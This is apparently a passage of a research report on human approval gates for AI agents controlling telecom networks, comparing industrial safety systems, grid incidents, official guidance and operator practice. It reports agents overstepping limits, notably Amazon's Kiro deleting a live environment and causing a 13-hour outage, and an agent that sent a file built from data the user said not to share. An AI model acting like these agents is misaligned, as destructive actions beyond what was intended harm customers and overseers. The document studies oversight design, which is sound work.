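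### Which remedies have evidence

Giving reviewers better evidence has some of the most direct support. In the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, a typical unsafe request was to send a file to an approved recipient. The request looked harmless, but the agent had built the file from data the user had said not to share. One group saw an ordinary prompt. Another saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. A third saw the same facts with a sentence connecting them, which said what the file contained and who would receive it.

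| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding the information. The further gain from organising it may be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. That display also doubled the review time, which would lengthen the queue in a busy control room.

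People also need an accurate display to judge cases well. In AllPath, four trading strategies stayed in draft status for days, with the rules meant to limit losses switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. Zhang found the problem manually and added a "not monitored" label.

Asking operators to decide before they see the recommendation has had mixed results against automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier work in which it reduced over-reliance, but it did not help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered first ended up 52 percent correct, against 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Their first answers had been more accurate than their final ones. A control room could instead record the operator's first answer and send the case to a colleague if it conflicts with the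 recommendation. This would use the operator's independent judgement before the recommendation can change it, though the experiment did not test this approach.

A forced delay is a cruder way to slow people down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes "strategic friction" to keep users engaged with an agent's output. In the table above, people who read the log took the longest but approved more unsafe requests than those who saw the consequence, which suggests that extra time alone doesn't guarantee better decisions. A pause probably helps only if the operator has something useful to check during it.

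Planted test cases, such as Anthropic's swapped command, measure attention well. That command exposed a weakness that a 97 percent approval rate could not. Such tests may or may not also improve attention. Bainbridge warned that operators would lose trust in automation that was deliberately made to fail more often. A company can reduce that risk by telling operators that tests occur and showing them the result immediately after each one. Tests also take up operators' time, so real cases wait longer. Estimating an operator's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 planted cases, or 12 eight-hour shifts at one case an hour.

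As with verifiers, the gain from a second reviewer depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each independently approved 24 percent of unsafe requests and either could refuse a request, only about 6 percent of unsafe requests would be approved, but the share of safe requests refused would rise from 14 to about 26 percent. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that two people who see the same wrong suggestion are unlikely to make independent mistakes. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the first one's answer nor, if possible, the software's recommendation. The gain can be small: adding a person to Anthropic's classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

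Practice in manual control is the remedy closest to Bainbridge's original argument. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is impractical, simulator training. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Her final irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

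The evidence that practice helps is indirect. Experience gave the mammography readers some protection, but it made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. In the radiography study, wrong feedback reduced students' accuracy more than that of the participants as a whole. For network staff, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* suggests periodic manual exercises and training on replays of past incidents. Any benefit would take months or years to appear, as would the loss of skill that the training is meant to prevent. The same survey, which covers work up to 28 August 2026, found no study devoted mainly to the long-term effects of an operational language-model agent on the people who work with it. A telecom company that installs a gate now would have to collect that evidence itself, for example by testing its operators on the same kinds of replayed cases every few months.

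## Human gates in process plants, nuclear reactors and power grids

The process, nuclear and power industries have divided decisions between machines and operators for decades, and their standards and accident reports show how well those divisions work. Automatic systems usually shut down process plants and nuclear reactors without human approval, and a person decides when to restart them. This approach doesn't work for power grids, because a shutdown is the accident grid operators are trying to prevent.

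### Voting to shut down a plant

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps pressures, temperatures and tank levels near their targets. A separate *safety instrumented system* takes over if a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. It has sensors, a logic unit, and valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state, for example by cutting off the fuel to a furnace. Engineers call this action a trip. IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in the process industries.

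A single pressure sensor can miss a dangerous pressure, or it can report one that isn't there and stop production for nothing. Many plants therefore install several sensors and have them vote. In the notation that Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains, "two out of three" means that the plant has three devices and trips if two of them vote for it. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of reporting a false one:

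| Votes needed to trip | Danger missed, if failures are independent | Danger missed, if a tenth of failures are shared | False trip, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One out of one | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

A plant with two sensors can have either few missed dangers or few false trips, but a two-out-of-three vote gives it both, which is why GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes that design as tolerating both kinds of failure. The vote misses a danger only if at least two sensors fail together. The chance that a given pair fails while the third sensor works is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. Adding this chance for all three pairs to the one-in-a-million chance that all three sensors fail gives about 0.03 percent.

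The third column assumes that a tenth of each sensor's failures also disable the others, perhaps because a technician miscalibrated them all. These shared failures alone make the vote fail 0.1 percent of the time. Independent failures add only about 0.02 percent, so four fifths of the missed dangers come from shared causes. AI verifiers with correlated errors have the same weakness.

Engineers call the shared fraction β. The formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also accounts for how long a fault stays hidden. A stuck sensor may look normal until someone tests it, so with yearly tests a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. For the sensors above, ignoring repair time, the formula gives a failure chance of about 0.13 percent with yearly tests and 0.06 percent with tests every six months. Testing twice as often cuts the part of that chance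 due to independent faults to a quarter, but only halves the part due to shared faults. A realistic β has to come from records of real failures. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) compiles values for the petroleum industry from operating experience.

If only one of three sensors reports danger, the plant keeps running. A well-designed system also raises an alarm, because either that sensor is faulty or the other two have missed something. This is the closest that a voting system comes to a human gate, since the sensor's signal is in effect a proposal to trip the plant, and a person has to find out whether it was correct. The answer matters even if the plant is in no danger, because if one sensor has failed and can no longer report danger, the other two must both report it to cause a trip. The chance of missing a danger then rises from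 0.03 percent to about 2 percent until someone repairs the sensor.

PRGA's veto works like a one-out-of-two trip, and the table shows the false refusals that result. Falsely refusing a cell sleep does much less harm than a false trip at a refinery, which stops production and forces a restart.

### When an operator's response counts as protection

Plants guard against some dangers by relying on a person to hear an alarm and act. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains when inspectors should accept this as protection against a major accident. The arrangement must include a sensor, an alarm, an operator's response, and equipment that carries out the response, such as a valve. An alarm doesn't qualify if the operator can't do anything effective in response.

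HSE sets stricter rules for these alarms than for ordinary ones, with more documentation, training, maintenance and testing. Under the simpler rules, a company can claim that an alarm and its operator together reduce risk by up to a factor of 10. If it claims more, HSE treats the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, and the company has to follow the British version of IEC 61511.

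A factor of 10 means the operator fails to act correctly one time in ten. HSE's *Control systems* gives this as the typical assumption for a well-designed system. Suppose a control fault would overfill a tank once every ten years. With an alarm and an operator, the tank would overfill about once in 100 years. With a two-out-of-three trip instead, which fails 0.12 percent of the time, it would overfill about once in 8,000 years. With both, it would overfill about once in 80,000 years, but only if they fail independently. If the alarm and the trip use the same level sensors, one shared fault can defeat both.

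A telecom company shouldn't assume that its human gate also works nine times out of ten. In experiments by Anthropic, by Yan, and by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, people given ordinary approval prompts missed 40 to 86 percent of unsafe requests. Their task was harder than a plant operator's in one respect, because someone reviewing an agent's request has to work out whether anything is wrong. A plant operator who hears a high-level alarm has a prepared response, such as closing a particular valve. The company could make its gate more like a plant alarm by writing down, for each reason for escalation, what the operator should check and which results should lead to a refusal.

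### How many alarms one person can handle

The usual limits on alarm rates come from ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that run industrial sites. The US Chemical Safety Board's report on a fatal refinery fire, CSB (2024), sets out both:

| Source | Alarms for one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| ISA-18.2 | About 6 an hour on average | Very likely acceptable |
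| ISA-18.2 | About 12 an hour on average | The most an operator can manage |
| ISA-18.2 | More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood, which should occur less than about 1% of the time |
| EEMUA 191 | 20 to 100 in 10 minutes after an upset | Hard to cope with |
| EEMUA 191 | More than 100 in 10 minutes after an upset | The operator will very likely stop using the alarm system |

Twelve alarms an hour is one every five minutes. The network operator in the earlier queueing example needed five minutes for each escalated case, so that operator's limit would also be 12 an hour, with no breaks. The example's rate of 9 cases an hour was already between ISA's two averages.

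ISA-18.2 measures alarm performance over at least 30 days. It limits alarm floods to 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month, so a control room could spend almost an entire shift in flood and still meet the target. In January and February 2022, one console at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, was in flood less than 0.5% of the time. On 20 September 2022, the same console received 3,712 alarms in 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds.

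A leak that morning had shut down one of the refinery's units and left its crude oil tower unstable. In the early evening, naphtha, a flammable liquid, surged out of the tower and began to fill a drum. To make room, an operator opened a valve to a gas plant that was supposed to be out of use. The naphtha overflowed from there into another drum, which supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

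The high-level alarm on the fuel gas drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. The refinery counted this alarm and the operator's response to it as one of its safeguards. But the console received 55 alarms in the seven minutes before anyone in the control room radioed the staff outside. Two employees then drained liquid from the drum onto the ground, probably believing it was a water-based solution. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and both men died.

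The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes pointed to the cause. It reported a high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, and at one point it sounded 22 times in a minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m. The one-in-ten assumption about operators doesn't hold in such conditions, because the same upset that makes an alarm important sets off hundreds of others that hide it. Escalations that cluster during a network fault could hide the most serious case in the same way.

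The refinery could have reached a safe state hours earlier. In a meeting that afternoon, managers considered shutting the tower down or recirculating its oil without adding more, and decided against both. Under a procedure that the refinery adopted after the fire, the tower's repeated high pressure would have required one of those steps before noon. Managers no longer have to make that judgement during an upset, because engineers have made it beforehand. Shutting down has a drawback, though, because operators must later restart the process. During a restart in July 2022, the same console was in alarm flood 13 percent of the time.

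The CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, including their length and peak rate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) lists this request as still open in May 2025, although ISA had agreed to make the change. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that EEMUA has released a fourth edition of its guide with new material on remote sites. The refinery's new owner now measures alarm floods daily and investigates any console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. A telecom company should count escalations over similarly short periods, since a monthly rate would hide an hour in which its operator could not keep up.

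### Nuclear reactors

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as power, temperature and coolant pressure through several separate channels. If readings from enough channels cross a limit, the system stops the nuclear chain reaction without waiting for an operator, usually by inserting control rods into the core, which takes a few seconds. The fuel still produces heat afterwards, about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first, so it still needs cooling. Automatic systems start emergency cooling if the plant needs it, and the operators gradually take over.

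Designers have to decide how soon after an accident begins they can rely on those operators. Safety analyses commonly assume no useful human action for the first 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, but the plant must survive that period without their help.

The American Nuclear Society's standard on the timing of operators' safety actions has used several time intervals. According to a GlobalSpec summary, one early edition helped designers determine whether an operator could perform a safety action or whether the plant needed automatic protection or a redesign. A later GlobalSpec summary describes the intervals as the minimum times designers had to allow before relying on an operator's action. The intervals included a safety margin, and the society did not intend them as estimates of how fast operators work.

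The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions. Tracking and documentation matter because a new control panel or procedure can make an old estimate wrong. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review plan (NRC, 2016) covers plant modifications that change what people have to do, including small ones.

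The same method would suit a human gate in a network. A company could time its operators on replayed cases, add a margin, and compare the result with how long the fault would take to do serious harm. If operators need six minutes and a routing fault spreads in two, the company should automate the first protective step.

People have more authority over a reactor's recovery. Under IEEE 603, an American standard for reactor safety systems, a protective action must finish once it starts, and an operator must deliberately return the system to normal. The reactor can't restart just because a low-pressure reading has ended, for instance. IEC 61511 has a similar default for process plants, which stay in the safe state until someone resets the system. In both industries, the human gate comes after the automatic action, when the process has stopped and staff can take hours or days to find the cause.

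### Power grids

A grid's fastest protections also work without people. Relays disconnect a short-circuited line in a fraction of a second, and generators disconnect themselves if the voltage rises high enough to damage them. If the grid suddenly loses several power stations, automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to prevent a wider collapse. Dispatchers in the control room make the slower decisions, such as when to switch a line, start a power station or change the flow of electricity to a neighbouring country.

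The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what can happen when a manual task suddenly becomes urgent. The sequence below comes from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Experts from two grid companies unaffected by the blackout led the panel, which also included regulators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
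| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

The sequence took 24 seconds. High voltage caused generators to disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. Many of those generators had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage.

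Automatic load shedding started in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse, because it was designed for a shortage of power, not for excessive voltage. It may even have been the wrong response. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that cutting off customers can make high voltage worse. Lines that carry less power absorb less reactive power, which leaves more of it on the grid.

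Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage. These are coils that absorb reactive power, and Spanish dispatchers connect and disconnect them manually. The voltage had been swinging for part of the morning, and dispatchers had disconnected some of the coils while it was low. At 12:32, about 58 percent of the coils' capacity was connected. Dispatchers ran out of time to connect more because they had to decide on and carry out each connection, according to Power Magazine's account of the report.

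Automatic switching might have helped, but a switch that reacted immediately could have connected and disconnected the same coil with each swing in voltage. Bialek (2026) points out that, to avoid unnecessary operation, transformers with automatic voltage adjustment have built-in delays and do not respond to small changes. These delays were one of the technical reasons that Spain's voltage control was slow that day. Automation removes the time a person needs to decide, but engineers may have to add back some delay to prevent repeated switching.

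Faster switching might not have prevented the blackout on its own. ENTSO-E found no single root cause. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required, and renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts (Portugal allowed 420), which left little margin before generators disconnected. Spain's grid operator has since begun authorising renewable plants to help control voltage, according to Bialek.

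Dispatchers took more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage over the morning, according to EPRI, which warns that so many can make it hard for people to keep track of the grid. Analysis software in control rooms often runs every five or ten minutes, so a rapid series of actions can make its results out of date. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and they have an interest in how much blame falls on the grid operator. But ENTSO-E's panel also lists the manual operation of the coils among the causes.

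Some of the dispatchers' other decisions were better suited to people. Spain's grid had been oscillating against the rest of Europe's, and dispatchers damped the oscillations by following a protocol agreed with France. This also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. Someone had to weigh the danger of oscillations against the danger of high voltage. Connecting a coil when the voltage is too high rarely requires that kind of judgement, so it is a better candidate for automation.

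### When there is no safe state

The industries differ mainly in whether the system has somewhere safe to go:

| System | Automatic response to danger | Is there a safe state that it can reach quickly? | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | Trip | Usually | When to restart |
| Nuclear reactor | Stop the chain reaction and start cooling if needed | Partly, since cooling must continue | Longer-term cooling, reset and restart |
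| Power grid | Disconnect faulty equipment and shed load | No, since a full shutdown is a blackout | Switching, generation and flows between countries |
| Mobile network, cell sleep | Refuse the command | Yes, the cell stays awake | Doubtful cases |
| Mobile network, spreading fault | Isolate the suspect equipment | Only for that equipment | Wider changes |

A plant's designers can choose a voting rule that favours a trip, or automatic shutdown, when sensors disagree about a danger, because a trip makes the process safe and a mistaken one mainly loses production. A mobile network as a whole has no equivalent safe state. Turning it off would stop emergency calls, and restoring yesterday's configuration is itself a change that can go wrong. The company running the network can't count on an automatic shutdown to limit the harm from a bad command, so it has a stronger reason than a plant has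 to have a person check doubtful commands before release.

The Spanish blackout limits that argument. The lack of a safe state makes it more important to get a decision right, but it doesn't give anyone more time to make it. A human gate would have been useless in those 24 seconds. It might have been useful earlier that morning, for example if software had required a dispatcher to confirm a line switch that would leave too little voltage margin. In a network, the gate likewise belongs before a planned change uses up the spare capacity that operators would need in a fault.

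Designers can also create local safe states in a system that has no overall safe state. For example, a cell can stay awake, or a router can be isolated if its neighbours can carry its traffic. The company can then replace some urgent human decisions with an automatic response and a later human decision about recovery, as plants and reactors do. These local states must also be safe for the wider system. Spain's generators disconnected to protect themselves and helped bring down the grid.

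### Official guidance on AI in control systems

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) led the work. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise more complicated safety and security questions in such systems, but companies can also apply it to older forms of automation.

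The agencies' strongest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these systems, partly because they may invent information. The agencies expect smaller predictive models to run close to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault, and language models to work mainly in business systems on data exported from the plant. A language-model planner that proposes changes to live radio equipment would go beyond that role, although with an executor like PRGA's, the model does not make the final decision.

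The guidance separates AI that only makes recommendations from AI that changes the equipment's behaviour. A company can put recommendations through the approval process that it already uses for other changes. AI with direct control needs more caution, because a problem can grow before operators know about it. The agencies advise companies to limit such control unless there is a human in the loop. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they suggest three kinds of trigger for bringing in a person:

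- A measurement crosses a safety threshold.
- A different sensor gives a conflicting reading.
- The system changes state.

The second trigger resembles a two-out-of-three vote in which one sensor's reading differs from the other two. It might also have caught the frozen traffic counter that misled both of PRGA's verifiers in the earlier example. The agencies also suggest training staff to check an AI's output with their own senses, or with separate readings of vibration, temperature or voltage.

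Companies should be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and should set performance limits below which this happens. Conventional automation is the better fallback when a process moves too fast for an operator, because a fixed rule responds immediately and engineers can test it thoroughly. For example, an AI system that adjusts a furnace might return control to the old controller as soon as its predictions become unreliable, while the safety instrumented system can trip the furnace under either controller. The operator would then decide whether to switch the AI back on, so the human gate is again at recovery.

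The agencies recognise that these fallbacks can weaken over time. People who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and false alarms from AI add to an operator's workload. Their example of a maintenance system therefore requires false alarms to be rare and alarms to include enough context for staff to act on them. But the guidance sets no maximum alarm rate, no minimum time for an operator to respond and no figure for how reliable the operator has to be. Process plants and reactors have methods for all three, which a company could apply to an AI system now.

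The guidance is voluntary. The agencies note that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. A company that wants an AI planner to control physical equipment therefore has to build much of the safety case itself.

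## Telecom networks: current practice and legal requirements

Telecom operators already let software change their live networks without human approval, mostly when the change is local and familiar. At T-Mobile in the United States, software adjusts the antennas at a cell site when nearby sites fail, to cover part of the gap. John Saw, the company's technology chief, told Reuters that during a winter storm in January 2026 the software restored coverage to about 66 percent of customers within an hour and 90 percent within eight hours (CNA, *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*). Most customers had service again before the power came back.

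A human gate would have suited this job badly. If the storm had disabled 200 sites and an engineer had spent five minutes reviewing each antenna change, the reviews would have taken nearly 17 hours. A poor adjustment would also have done limited harm, because people in the coverage gap already had no service. However, turning an antenna towards them could have weakened the signal for the antenna's existing customers.

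AT&T uses software to read trouble tickets, identify likely repairs, and sometimes carry them out. Its technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that handing a whole network to autonomous systems is "years away" because people still have to solve the complex problems. AT&T's safeguards include human oversight of access to data, which protects customers' records but wouldn't prevent a bad change to the network.

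According to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026), Verizon has eliminated manual work from one narrow process, the transfer of wireless home-broadband connections between radio technologies. An application that the company wrote itself now handles these transfers. Verizon is extending the Ericsson controller that runs the application to its whole network, and plans to test other applications that detect faulty cells and explain the causes.

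Nokia and Google Cloud have chosen a much stricter arrangement for fault repair. TeckNexus' *2027 Intelligence Programs* describes six agents in Nokia's monitoring software that analyse faults and recommend repairs, while engineers must approve any action that touches the network. There is therefore no need to decide what should trigger a human review, but the target of resolving faults 50 to 80 percent faster depends partly on how quickly engineers respond.

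### Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian

Deutsche Telekom gives a fuller account of an agent that changes a live network. Its RAN Guardian Agent, built with Google's Gemini 2.5, prepares the mobile network for events that draw crowds. It has three parts:

- The first searches public sources, such as online directories and social media, for coming events in Germany. It estimates their size and location and checks the information automatically.
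- The second compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas, watches the network in real time and recommends measures if it finds a shortage.
- The third carries out those measures, for example by reallocating network resources or changing configurations, and records the results.

By this description, all three parts can run unattended, including the one that changes the network. Work that used to take about an hour now takes a few minutes. Deutsche Telekom says the agent supports its network staff, but it doesn't mention an approval step or a risk threshold for requiring one.

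A human gate could suit this agent better than the time saving suggests. The company knows about a Christmas market days ahead, so an engineer could approve Saturday's plan on Friday without delaying anything. But if a crowd formed suddenly, the request would wait 15 minutes on average in the control room from the queueing example, and much of the benefit of a quick response would be gone before anyone opened it. The company could require approval for planned changes above a certain size and let the agent handle surges within fixed limits.

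Deutsche Telekom is turning RAN Guardian into MINDR, which works across several parts of the network and can respond to anomalies in real time, according to RCR Wireless' *Deutsche Telekom pushes AI at MWC 2026* (2026). Because MINDR also works outside the radio network, its mistakes could spread further than a mistaken event forecast, which might leave one antenna with the wrong settings. The limits that suited RAN Guardian may therefore not suit MINDR.

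### A count of 50 telecom operators

Individual announcements are a poor guide to the whole industry because companies choose which successes to publicise. TeckNexus, a research and consulting firm, tried to correct for this by reviewing AI agents at 50 telecom operators. In *AI Agents in Telecom*, the firm says it checked each deployment against named sources such as earnings calls and analyst reports. It rated the agents' autonomy and the strength of the evidence.

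CorCom, an Italian trade publication, reports that at 54 percent of the companies, people still carry out the actions that agents recommend. At 42 percent, agents complete routine tasks and people deal only with exceptions. Only one company's autonomy was independently confirmed to be above that level. In a sample of 50, these figures correspond to 27, 21 and 1 companies, which leaves one unaccounted for.

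The headline shares, including the 42 percent figure, appear to combine the study's agents in customer service, network operations, the radio network and back offices, so 42 percent is not the share of mobile networks that run themselves. The one company at the top is probably e&, which CorCom names as the only one to have reached full autonomy with customers. It did so by running a shop without staff. No network agent in the study was fully autonomous, though network agents were slightly more independent on average than those that serve customers.

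The study found six network programmes that stood out for their autonomy, at China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, Liberty Global, stc and Vodafone Türkiye. North American companies had put nearly all their investment into tools for customers, and their use of network agents was well below the world average. One likely reason this differs from the examples from T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon is that older automation, such as software that adjusts antennas by fixed rules, doesn't count as an AI agent even though it changes the network without approval.

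There are other reasons to treat the TeckNexus study with caution. Earnings calls and analyst reports often repeat what a company says about itself, so checking a claim against them is a more reliable way to confirm that an agent exists than to determine how much freedom it has. TeckNexus also sells research and planning tools to the industry it rates. Finally, the study counts companies rather than decisions, so the 42 percent could include both a company where agents settle 99 percent of cases and one where they settle 20 percent.

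However, a second tracker, *Agentic AI in telecoms* (Okeleke, 2026), a report for the consultancy Analysys Mason based on more than 46 projects, concludes that most telecom operators are still piloting such agents. Both findings can be true, since a company may let one agent handle routine tasks while most of its projects remain trials. TeckNexus' analysts believe that companies could go further but are choosing not to because a mistake could affect a household's connection or a customer's bill. Okeleke concludes that companies must first build the right foundations, which suggests that some can't go further yet.

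### What the industry bodies ask for

Mobile network companies set out their own requirements through the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN). In *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), NGMN calls for agents at Level 4 of the industry's autonomy scale to deal with routine and complex faults within limits set by people, who would handle only the exceptions. For a high-risk repair step, the agent could either wait for approval or work supervised by someone who can intervene. Even for critical changes, NGMN says only that an extra human approval or an automated certification step might be necessary before deployment.

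NGMN handles disagreement between agents differently from PRGA. Suppose the radio network's agent attributes a fault to the radio equipment, the core network's agent attributes it to the core, and their repairs conflict. In NGMN's example, a supervising agent compares the evidence and decides. A person takes part if company policy requires approval for that kind of action or the agents can't resolve the conflict. This saves operators' time, but the supervising agent may make the same mistakes as the other agents, so someone should check a sample of its decisions.

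NGMN also proposes giving an agent more freedom as it builds a good record. A company might first run the agent under supervision or on a small part of the network, then widen its authority in steps. Each agent would be scored on different qualities based on its past behaviour, with older results counting for less. It would also need separate scores for each type of action, because success with one kind of change is poor evidence about another, as the Rogers outage showed. NGMN notes that an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass a test it passed before.

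Its requirements for stopping an agent are more definite. A kill switch must start an orderly shutdown that protects the live network and saves the logs, rather than simply cut the agent off, because an abrupt stop could leave a change half finished. Either a person or a crossed limit can trigger the shutdown.

NGMN says little about the human gate itself, which it lists as a gap in the industry's work. Existing frameworks don't adequately cover how engineers receive escalations, check an agent's decision or override it while the network is running. Many of the screens engineers would need do not exist yet. NGMN warns that companies may each invent their own solution, leading to inconsistent safety practices. It does not write standards, so it can only ask others to close the gap. According to Infocom, NGMN's chairman, Laurent Leboucher of Orange, calls for safeguards and human intervention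 when needed, but also says companies will have to take controlled risks to learn.

TM Forum is addressing part of this gap with a guide, IG1507, *Intervention and Control for Agentic Operation*, which Wu lists as a version 1.0.0 draft. Wu's Internet-Draft uses "control" for limits fixed before an agent acts and "intervention" for an emergency response after something has gone wrong. A human gate needs both, because the rule that triggers it is a form of control, and an operator may still have to intervene in an action that the rule let through. In a separate project, *Turning agentic AI into a safe scalable operational capability*, TM Forum calls for agents that act only within controlled boundaries, with human oversight and a record of their actions.

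The association has also begun to certify how companies govern their AI. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes the scheme, which TM Forum announced in October 2026 with the consultancy Accenture and ten founding telecom companies. Guy Lupo, who leads the work, says a company can reach Level 4 and still not be trusted. Applicants must provide evidence about their policies, people, processes and technical controls. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72 percent of telecom companies considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14 percent could support that with evidence.

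Useful evidence about a human gate would include how quickly operators answer and how many planted dangers they catch. A log showing that someone approved each escalated action would be much weaker evidence. The winning entry at a TM Forum programming contest that month stopped a simulated network's agents when they crossed set limits, then passed the decision to a person. That demonstrates the mechanism, but such a contest can't show how well an engineer on a night shift would use it.

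### Two cases at Amazon

Cloud companies automate changes at a larger scale than telecom operators do, and some of their failures show where a gate would have helped. Cloud failures can also affect telecom operators directly. For example, RAN Guardian runs on Google's cloud services, so a fault there could disable an agent or the screen on which engineers review its requests.

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with the race between two programs described earlier, in which a slow program replaced a newer plan for directing traffic with an old one. According to AWS's account of the incident, a clean-up process then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, although it was now the plan in use. This removed every internet address for the regional entrance to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The automation could not repair the damage,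 so engineers had to. They identified the cause after about 50 minutes and restored the addresses about an hour and three quarters after that, but some other services did not recover until the following afternoon.

Asking a person to approve each traffic plan would not have prevented this. The programs produced plans continually, and the old plan was correct when it was new, so a reviewer would probably have approved it before the error occurred. A human gate on the deletion could have worked, because the clean-up wasn't urgent and the system could have kept using the old addresses during the review. But a fixed rule against removing a major service's last address would have been faster and more reliable, since that decision doesn't need an engineer's judgment.

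AWS switched off the two programs worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a related system could remove at once when its health checks failed. Neither measure requires a person to approve routine changes.

Amazon's second case involved an AI agent, and this time the company did add human review. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in December 2025. The agent deleted the system's environment to rebuild it, and a service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad access permissions rather than the AI. It then required review by a colleague for access to live systems.

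A human gate would have had a good chance of preventing the deletion. Nothing in the report suggests an emergency, so the agent could have waited for an answer. Deleting a live environment is also easy to recognise as dangerous. Amazon's explanation matters because Kiro normally asks before it acts. If an engineer's permissions let the agent act without asking, the company already had a gate that the agent could bypass.

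In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after several outages, Amazon's retail business would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI, saying that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

If Amazon is right about the causes, such a rule would have stopped few of those outages. It selects changes by whether an engineer used AI, so it would send a harmless AI-assisted correction to a senior colleague but let through a dangerous change typed by hand. Reviews could also take a lot of senior engineers' time. At 15 minutes per review, ten engineers who each made four AI-assisted changes a day would need ten hours of review daily. Requiring review based on how much damage a change could do, regardless of who or what wrote it, would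 use that time better. A rule for AI-assisted changes is easier to defend as a temporary measure while a company learns which mistakes its new tools make.

### When EU law treats network control as high-risk

No law required Amazon to add these reviews. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that serves as a *safety component* in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. The EU law on critical entities, to which the Act refers, counts public telecom networks as part of that infrastructure. It is harder to determine which of a network's AI systems are safety components.

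The Act generally defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people's health, safety or property. Its introductory text is narrower for critical infrastructure, where safety components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. The examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The introductory text isn't binding, but courts use it to interpret the rest of the Act.

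| System | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that controls fire alarms in a data centre | Yes | Close to the Act's own example |
| Planner that puts cells to sleep | No | Its purpose is to save energy |
| Agent that adds capacity for a Christmas market | No | It improves service |
| Agent that keeps emergency calls working after sites fail | Unclear | It protects people, but may also be necessary for the network to function |
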